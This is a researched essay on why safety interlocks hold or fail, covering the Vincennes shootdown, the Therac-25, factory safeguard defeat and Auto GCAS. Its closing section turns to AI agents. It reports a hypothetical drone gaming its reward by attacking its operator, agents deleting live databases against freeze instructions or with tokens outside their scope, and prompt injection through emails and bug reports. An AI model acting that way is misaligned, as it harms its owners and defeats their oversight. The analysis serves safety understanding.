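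Several crew members instead remembered an aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet at 445 or 450 knots. The ship's official report that evening included the same altitude and descent, and a speed of 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* says that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The ship's tapes contained the correct figures, but they did not leave the ship for analysis until two days later.

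### Where the fighter came from

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. To query an aircraft, the identification supervisor used a separate panel that accepted replies only from around a chosen distance. Selecting a moving aircraft on the main screen did not make the panel follow it. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left the panel set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. At an average of about 270 knots, the airliner would by then have moved

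270 × 90 / 3,600 ≈ 7 nautical miles

closer to the ship. A parked military aircraft could have answered in its place, because atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. The panel showed Mode 2 code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty never established which aircraft had sent it, but the explanation fits the equipment well. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2.

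A changed track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the system soon renumbered it 4131. By 10:22, 4474 was assigned to another aircraft 110 miles away. Some later accounts suggest that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told about the wrong aircraft.

The recorded speeds give this theory some support. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, which was much closer to the speed the crew remembered than the airliner's was, and one operator did call up its details for five seconds. But at that moment the aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800. Fogarty's report also rules out a mix-up caused by two aircraft carrying the number 4131 on the data link at once. The investigators couldn't recover what Rogers and the two officers beside him had called up on their own consoles, so the theory remains possible but unproven.

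A simpler explanation for the supposed descent is that range was mistaken for altitude. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, called out the aircraft's range and altitude over a crowded voice circuit. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have swapped the two numbers, or given only ranges that others took for altitudes. A range of "12, 11, 10" miles, heard as thousands of feet, would suggest an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate of descent the coordinator reported.

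Starting from 11,000 feet at 15 miles, an aircraft descending that fast would have been at 6,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile, less than half the airliner's real altitude. One officer remembered 6,000 to 7,000 feet. Another operator remembered 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

The screens made such a slip hard to notice. The large displays that Rogers relied on could not show altitude. The smaller consoles showed it as a number with no sign of whether the aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to look twice and remember the first figure. The air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the display in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser showed it as a single line, so an airliner about three miles from the centre could look off course.

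After someone called the aircraft an F-14, the crew also had reasons to believe it. The aircraft was flying towards them during a gun battle with Iranian boats, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west looked as if it might be guiding an attack. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the readings to fit what he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

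The airliner's silence seemed to confirm the danger. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO counted seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Four more went out on the international distress frequency, which its pilots were supposed to monitor, but only one of those was specific to Flight 655. It came from *Sides* about 40 seconds before the missiles hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*. Iran's submission stated that the pilots spent 11 of those seconds talking to Bandar Abbas. Silence could mean that a fighter was ignoring the warnings, or that an airliner had not heard them or did not recognise itself as the target.

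### Why nobody stopped the launch

Several people had to act before the Vincennes could launch its missiles, but most of them were checking an order or passing on somebody else's judgement.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded American forces in the Gulf, approved the engagement from Bahrain and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, and the information that the aircraft was an approaching F-14 came from *Vincennes* itself. A second person had therefore approved the engagement without a second source of information.

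Rogers had seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser, which left the coordinator's post to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. The adviser accepted the reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. He was also the ship's main voice on a radio circuit, so he had less time to check anything.

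The missile system supervisor asked the coordinator to confirm the order to engage, got the confirmation and pressed the "firing authorize" button. Asking for confirmation could have caught a misheard order, but it didn't test whether the target was an F-14. Rogers then turned the firing key because his adviser had told him that the aircraft was attacking.

The combat information centre officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and correctly warned of a "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody appears to have followed it up.

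Rogers had already resisted some pressure to fire. At 20 miles, his adviser asked to engage, and Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of an F-14. At about 370 knots, the airliner took

10 / 370 × 3,600 ≈ 97 seconds

to cover the next ten miles. A machine programmed to fire at 20 miles would have destroyed it sooner. The captain's judgement bought a minute and a half, but nobody used the time to check the altitude or the code.

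### How *Sides* saw the same aircraft

Commander David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and concluded instead that the aircraft was no threat. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. He reasoned that the aircraft would not pass close to *Sides*, that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, that the aircraft was sending out no suspicious radar signals, and that similar flights had been harmless.

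Two of the frigate's operators identified the airliner as a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing them. An observer described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft. The last warning from *Sides* included the airliner's civil code, and an operator on *Vincennes* heard another ship issue a warning at about that time.

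The civil code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes too. But *Sides* had also locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft, which didn't react. According to Iran's submission, Carlson found this very unusual for an attacker. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar, so the lack of reaction suggested that the aircraft was an airliner.

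*Sides* is an imperfect comparison. It was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying toward it, so Carlson could dismiss the danger to his own ship without being sure that the aircraft was an airliner. Iran also pointed out that *Montgomery* had not treated the flight as hostile, but this is weak evidence because *Montgomery* never had the flight on radar. Still, *Sides* had useful information that never reached Rogers, who by then had tactical command of the ship.

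### Stress, screens or the captain?

The official explanation emphasised human error under stress. Gunfire shook the ship. After one gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell to the floor. By the end, the coordinator was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

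Iran rejected the psychological theory. The consoles displayed altitude and speed as numbers, and Iran did not believe that a dozen people had misread them. The crew had only reached the Gulf in May, so they should not have been exhausted. Most tellingly, the ship's own radio warnings had given the airliner's speed and rising altitude correctly.

The warnings are strong evidence that some of the crew read the numbers correctly. But in one warning the crew gave an accurate altitude of 7,000 feet and still addressed the aircraft as an "Iranian fighter", so someone could read the numbers correctly and still misidentify the aircraft. The 12 people also didn't all have to misread a screen, because one person could make the mistake and others could repeat it, particularly if they trusted the speaker. Iran's stronger claim, that the crew had not misidentified the airliner at all, fits poorly with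 their reports to Bahrain and their radio calls to an "Iranian F-14".

Poor display design helps explain why a false report went uncorrected. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent but recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification panel follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The adviser was wrong not to check the true altitude, which was on his console, but a crew in a gun battle is much more likely to notice an arrow pointing up or down than to compare two altitude readings taken several seconds apart.

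Other critics blamed Rogers for putting the ship in this position. Carlson later wrote that restraint was not the ship's strong point and that someone had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". Iran accused the ship of entering its territorial waters and looking for a chance to use force. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters during the fight.

In Rogers's defence, a superior had sent *Vincennes* north to help *Montgomery*, the gunboats had fired at his ship's helicopter, and commanders approved the ship's request to shoot back. The decision to pursue the boats explains why he was too busy to check a report that the climbing airliner was descending, and why an aircraft from Bandar Abbas seemed to be joining the attack, but it doesn't explain the error in the report. Stress, display design and the earlier decision to fight probably all contributed, and the displays would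 have been the easiest to improve.

Officials disagreed about whether the errors had mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would probably have fired. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty's view seems more persuasive, since Rogers had already held fire once for lack of evidence. But under a rule that treats every unknown aircraft as hostile, as Crowe described, removing a false sign of danger may not save an aircraft unless somebody also supplies evidence that it is harmless.

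### When is human approval an interlock?

Human approval adds protection only if the person has independent information, enough time to use it and a real option to refuse. Independent information matters because several approvals, like the locks in a fuze, multiply the protection only if they fail independently. Suppose one identification in 1,000 is wrong, and each of three people would approve a wrong one a tenth of the time. If they judge independently, all three approve only one in 1,000 of the wrong identifications, so the combined risk is one in a million. If the second and third follow the first, the risk is one in 10,000.

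Others nearby had independent information about Flight 655. *Sides* had its own radar picture. Air traffic controllers were talking to the pilots, but *Vincennes* could not hear them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. The ship's identification supervisor checked an airline timetable, but the flight was late. A fighter pilot might have recognised the airliner by sight, but no American fighter was near enough.

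On *Vincennes*, someone needed to check the mistaken voice reports against the ship's own computer, which was independent of them. On a Patriot battery, the useful check would have come from outside the computer. A designer therefore can't assume that either people or machines should always make the final decision. The check has to come from a source that the original error hasn't affected.

Rogers also had little time. Fogarty estimated that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat, and the captain spent most of that time on the gunboats. Crist thought the decision itself took less than a minute. Looking at a console would have taken a few seconds, and getting an answer from *Sides* perhaps longer.

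Waiting was risky. If the aircraft really had been an F-14 with ordinary bombs, it would have had to come within two miles to attack, which would have taken about 75 seconds from ten miles away at 385 knots. But the crew believed that Iranian F-14s might carry Maverick missiles, with a range of up to 13 miles, and the aircraft would soon be too close for the ship to use its own missiles. A check has to be quicker than the threat it is meant to assess, so designers need to build it in before the emergency.

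Rogers could refuse to fire, and he did so at 20 miles. But a captain who wrongly held fire might lose the ship, and the Navy had removed the captain of *Stark* after the ship failed to defend itself. Wrongly firing carried less personal risk. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered its withdrawal on Crowe's advice. This doesn't show that Rogers thought about his career, and the danger to his crew was reason enough to fire. But having a formal right to refuse doesn't make refusing easy. In December 2024, the captain of *Gettysburg* also had the authority to hold fire, but lacked a reliable picture of which aircraft were friendly.

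### What the Pentagon requires now

The current American policy, the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023).

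Much of the directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt them for further instructions. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and clearly show what the system is doing. The directive also lists human error and poor interaction between people and machines as possible causes of failure.

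Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, but not from the other requirements, if operators supervise them. An automatic gun used as a last line of defense, like Phalanx, would normally qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks are fast, but that speed also leaves a supervisor very little time to intervene.

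The *Vincennes* would easily have met the directive's requirement for human judgement, since its captain personally decided to fire. The directive's rules on testing and clear controls would have done more to protect Flight 655, because they might have exposed the missing altitude trend or the panel that stayed fixed on Bandar Abbas. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive inadequate for addressing the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

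On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December. CSIS wants the rules to treat the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system. *Vincennes* is a good argument for this, because the ship's missiles worked and the error arose earlier in the chain. Just Security argues for a more modest revision to tighten the definitions, since people often use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

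Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision would settle who is responsible, but Rogers was already responsible in 1988, and his responsibility did not prevent the shootdown. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If so, a legal duty to approve each attack would protect few people unless commanders also slowed the flow of targets or gave the reviewers a faster, independent way to check them.

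## Why do some interlocks stay reliable while others fail or are bypassed?

The weapon cases suggest that an interlock lasts if it measures its condition directly, shares few faults with whatever it guards and rarely gets in people's way. Those cases can't also test the idea, because it came from them. A hospital radiation machine, ordinary factories and a safety system on the F-16 fighter are a better test.

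### The machine that lost its interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a cancer-treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and three of them died of the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, which passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In its third position, a mirror and a lamp helped the operator aim, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the beam would run at the X-ray current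 with no target or filter in its path.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, an older machine with a computer added for convenience. The Therac-20 kept its original protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out some of this hardware, because software could make the same checks. The same program therefore set up the machine and checked the setup.

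In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected the mistake. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time a bug kept it from registering changes. The operator finished the correction before the magnets were set, so the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second.

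The detectors that measured the dose could not register such an intense beam, so the screen showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later, the same bug killed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

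The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The machine's good record was evidence that its hardware worked, not that the software routines AECL reused in the Therac-25 were safe. The interlocks also helped hide the bug, because for years nobody worked out why they kept tripping.

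A different bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program ran a test several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Whenever the counter was above zero, the program checked the turntable's position. But the counter could hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient was due to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

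Nobody has established which faults caused the other three overdoses. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a position switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company redesigned the switch and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing one bug at a time does not make a machine safe, because there is always another bug.

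In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position. This device would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, but it would not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was correctly positioned for electrons and only the beam was wrong. The machine needed a circuit that measured the beam itself to prevent that.

AECL agreed to add both in 1987, under pressure from hospitals and regulators. The new beam circuit cut the power after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller, an FDA official, could not rule out remaining software faults, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson and Turner object to designs in which one software error is enough to cause an accident, not to all use of software in dangerous machines.

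### When two safeguards fail together

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer choosing the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. The US Army's fuze engineers instead assume that software always fails.

Multiplying small probabilities is risky even when every number is right. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the safeguard has to work. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. Engineers allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables both. If each fails with probability q, then

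chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 percent, this comes to

0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1 in 9,900,

which is about a hundred times worse than the figure for independent safeguards.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps. A third safeguard exposed to that cause would lower the chance of failure only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000, while halving β to 5 percent would lower it to about 1 in 19,600. Once a designer has two decent safeguards, making them more different from each other is usually better than adding another.

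Engineers often assume a β between 1 and 10 percent for similar components. They can rarely measure it, because double failures are uncommon. Several checks inside one program may have a much higher β, since a single bug can disable them all.

A single fault can both create a danger and disable the protection against it, as happened in an F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power in cloud, 11 seconds after take-off, and its instruments showed a false horizon without indicating any failure. The fault also disabled the system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected.

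### Why people defeat safeguards

Even an independent interlock gives no protection once someone has taped its switch down. The best data on how often this happens come from German industry. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), collected answers from 839 people, most of them workplace-safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 percent of the machines in their companies. Their estimate included 17.2 percent where workers did so only for certain tasks and then restored the protection, and 10 percent where the change was permanent. Permanent changes are more dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about them.

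Workers mostly defeat the safeguards that get in their way. Among the respondents, 45.4 percent said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. Only 14.9 percent said this of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices, which interfere less with the work. The tasks they most often linked to defeating safeguards were clearing faults (63.3 percent), setting up (52.1 percent) and repairs (51.1 percent). A mechanic looking for a fault may need to watch the parts move, and if the machine has no safe mode for this, defeating the guard may be the only way to do the job. A small study for HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found much the same on computer-controlled machine tools, where managers and operators regarded the practice as normal.

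These figures are estimates, and nobody inspected the machines. The insurers recruited respondents at trade fairs and through social media, so the true share could be quite different. The trend is also unclear. Most respondents thought the practice had become less common over ten years. In a study published in 2006, about 1,000 experts told DGUV's predecessor that the practice affected at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines. But the newer report describes that study as covering metalworking, and the newer report's figure for wood and metal companies is 39.6 percent. If those are the right figures to compare, little has changed.

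The harm is just as hard to measure. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports roughly 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards, and DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) attributes about a quarter of accidents at machines to them. The second figure is an expert estimate, and the first may be too.

Managers seem to influence how often safeguards are bypassed. In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, it affected 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. Permanent changes to safeguards and accidents were both almost twice as common. Lax managers may also buy worse machines, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, stricter management can't be the whole remedy, because safeguards were still bypassed on more than a fifth of machines in the other companies.

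When DGUV asked what would help, 72.4 percent of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, which can tell a person from a machine part or detect that somebody has defeated them. A clear commitment from management came next, at 66.9 percent, and 53.5 percent chose safeguards that are harder to defeat. The survey recorded opinions and did not test any of these remedies. The large difference between doors and light barriers suggests that designers should first remove the reason for defeating a guard, for instance by adding a slow, safe mode for repairs. Removing the safeguard itself, as the Mark 35 torpedo's designers did with its second switch, makes sense only if something else protects against the danger.

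The Therac-25's operators did not need to bypass its interlocks, because the machine let them resume treatment by pressing "P" up to five times before it required a full reset. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, which the clinic attributed to harmless underdoses. An operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Leveson's advice to make recovery from a shutdown easy is therefore safe to follow only if the machine first checks, with an instrument that still works, that the danger has gone. AECL's final changes required a full reset after every dose-related fault, which would have given staff a strong reason to look for a workaround if false alarms had stayed as frequent.

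### Waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which lost power in South Korea, takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and they would soon stop using a system that kept interrupting them. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the design priorities for Auto GCAS in order: first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions.

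The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position and movement, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level at the last moment, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control. According to the manufacturer's description, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system, so it is an interlock only in a loose sense.

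Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of

250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 metres.

The aircraft then loses

1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

before it levels out. If the wings are already level, the system can wait until the aircraft is only a little more than 210 metres up. Acting two seconds earlier would leave a larger margin. But the aircraft comes down 125 metres every second, so the system would take over at 460 metres and interrupt any pilot who planned to pull up at 300.

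Waiting until the last moment also lets the system act without judging what the pilot intends. The computer can't tell whether a pilot is diving on purpose or has passed out, but a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would already have reacted by then, as Aviation Today (2018) explains.

Engineers could also test it again and again. According to Shapiro, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Under the 3/n rule that Sandia's engineers faced with nuclear parts, this supports a failure rate below about

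3 / 1,670 ≈ 1 in 560,

provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. The crews also looked for needless activations. On the final flight described by Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the F-16 flew low enough to kick up desert dirt without setting the system off.

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in 2014, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business. He gave these totals while announcing that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). In one case, a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet before it righted itself and climbed. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, had been calling "Two recover" over the radio.

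When the system had made only four saves, the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives and 14 or more aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. It has already saved more than 10 lives and nearly 14 aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The public count of saves can't confirm the 98 percent figure because it omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also omits the times the system interrupted a pilot for no reason.

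Poor data had already delayed the system for years. It was working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident statistics. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study he had received listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. He added the hours, and the corrected figures helped to revive the programme. The US Navy now plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

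Auto GCAS works even though it is software, largely because its task is so narrow. Terrain is fixed and undisguised, the aircraft can measure its own position, and climbing is almost always safe. The system does not prevent mid-air collisions or judge whether a target is hostile. The Therac-25's software also had a measurable task, checking whether a turntable was in position, but it was checking its own work. Auto GCAS checks a pilot, and its computer keeps working if the pilot loses consciousness. The South Korean crash showed that the pilot and the computer are less independent when the electricity fails.

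### The designs compared

The public can't rank most of these designs by reliability without knowing both how often each one had to work and how often it failed. Nobody has published such a count for the Mark 37's contacts, the Navy's gun cutouts or the Aegis check for friendly replies, and the Pentagon classifies Patriot's detailed test results. The published figures for fuzes and nuclear weapons are design limits rather than measured failure rates. None of the 32 recognised American nuclear weapon accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but by the same 3/n rule that would show only that the chance of one per accident was below about 9 percent.

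A lack of reported failures proves even less when nobody is collecting reports. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In February 1986, seven months after the overdose in Hamilton, AECL told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. An entry of "none published" in the table therefore does not rule out failures.

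| Design | Condition sensed | Independence | State after a fault | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave door switches | Door open | Two or more switches and a monitor | Off, unless a short circuit bypasses them | One loose connector bypassed them all |
| Torpedo arming gear | Distance run | Separate from steering | Unarmed if the gears jam | *Tang*: armed, then circled back |
| Mark 37 cut-off | Turn from firing course | Shares the steering gyro | Stuck gyro leaves it running | None published |
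| Mark 24 depth ceiling | Water pressure | Separate from the hydrophones | Not known | Hit *Gylfe* and *Biter* after air crashes |
| Gun firing cutout | Barrel's bearing and elevation | Separate cam for each gun | Broken wire blocks firing; short circuit allows it | Ships hit their own structure |
| Artillery fuze locks | Acceleration and spin | Two different stimuli | Usually unarmed | No public failure count |
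| Nuclear strong link | Unique signal | Pattern not stored in the weapon | Locked; weak link fails first in a fire | None published |
| Aegis IFF check | Valid friendly reply | May share software with other checks | Missing reply allows firing | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
| Patriot standby | Launcher setting | Same switch prepares and permits a launch | Not known | F/A-18 shot down, 2003 |
| Human approval | A person's judgement | Often relies on the same reports | Depends on the firing mode | *Vincennes*, 1988 |
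| Therac-25 software checks | Turntable position and beam settings | Same program runs the machine | Beam can still fire | Six overdoses |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path against terrain | Separate from the pilot; shares power with instruments | Pilot has no protection | South Korea, 2023 |

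## How do AI agents come to harm the people they work for?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its own operator. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) covered the conference for its host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In Hamilton's story, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and missed out on them whenever the operator refused a strike, so it attacked the operator. After the developers trained it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

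None of this happened. The society added a correction calling the story a "thought experiment" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). According to a longer version in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the idea came from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment," though he still thought the outcome plausible.

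The reasoning behind the story is sound as far as it goes. If each missile site is worth g points, the operator will veto v of them, and killing the operator costs P points, then a drone that only maximises points will attack the operator whenever

v × g > P.

Raising P protects the operator but not the tower. The story also assumes that the drone can fire without permission, so nothing enforces the operator's "no". If the weapon had stayed locked until the operator approved each shot, the drone could not have fired at the operator, and destroying the tower would have cut off its only source of approvals.

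### From text to action

Most of the AI agents in use today handle files, email and money. Each is built around a language model, which reads and produces text. The owner types a task, and the model responds with a tool call, a short structured request such as a database command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses the next call. This loop can run hundreds of times without anyone looking at it.

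The model can delete data only through the software around it, which uses the owner's password or access token. The database checks only that the credential is valid. The arm/safe switch in the Goldsboro bombs had the same weakness, because it responded to 28 volts on the right wire wherever the voltage came from.

The three ways weapons harm their own side all have counterparts in AI agents. An agent can run a destructive command that nobody wanted, mistake a stranger's text for its owner's instruction, or give a false report that its owner believes.

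The harm can have three kinds of cause, which headlines about "rogue" AI tend to blur. In an accident, the agent is working on the owner's task and gets it wrong. In a hijacking, an outsider steers the agent. In the third kind, no outsider is involved, and the model acts against the owner's wishes even though its written reasoning shows it had registered them. People loosely call this the model's own choice, though nobody knows whether a model wants anything. The distinction still matters because clearer instructions might prevent an accident but are much less likely to help when the model has already disregarded clear ones.

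### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code. Nine days into the project, he told the agent to stop changing the code, and it then erased his database of business contacts (*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*). The database was live (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

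When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgement. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, and people who make mistakes often write that they panicked. No one has identified a purpose for the deletion, so it was most likely an accident. The freeze was only a sentence in the conversation, so it could warn the agent but, unlike an interlock, could not stop it.

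An agent can also harm its user by losing an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw began deleting Yue's email. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox held more text than the model could take in at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue sent messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

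Two months later a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The command took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The accident was therefore also a common-cause failure. Railway later recovered the data.

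Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. It classes 622 of them as destructive actions, and 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. About four in ten involved no real damage. An AI model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified them. The site also can't calculate a rate, because it doesn't know how many tasks went well.

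### Orders from strangers

An agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the owner's instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails says that the assistant should forward all invoices to an outside address. A secretary would recognise this as a request from a stranger. Developers train models to recognise it too, but ordinary text carries nothing like a coded IFF reply, so the model has to judge from the text who is giving the order. A clever enough email can make the model mistake a stranger's order for the owner's, even when the software has no fault.

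Attackers have already used prompt injection against real companies. The developers of Cline, a popular coding assistant, had an AI agent sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that the text of a report could take over this agent and eventually expose the credentials for publishing Cline. Somebody then published an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it.

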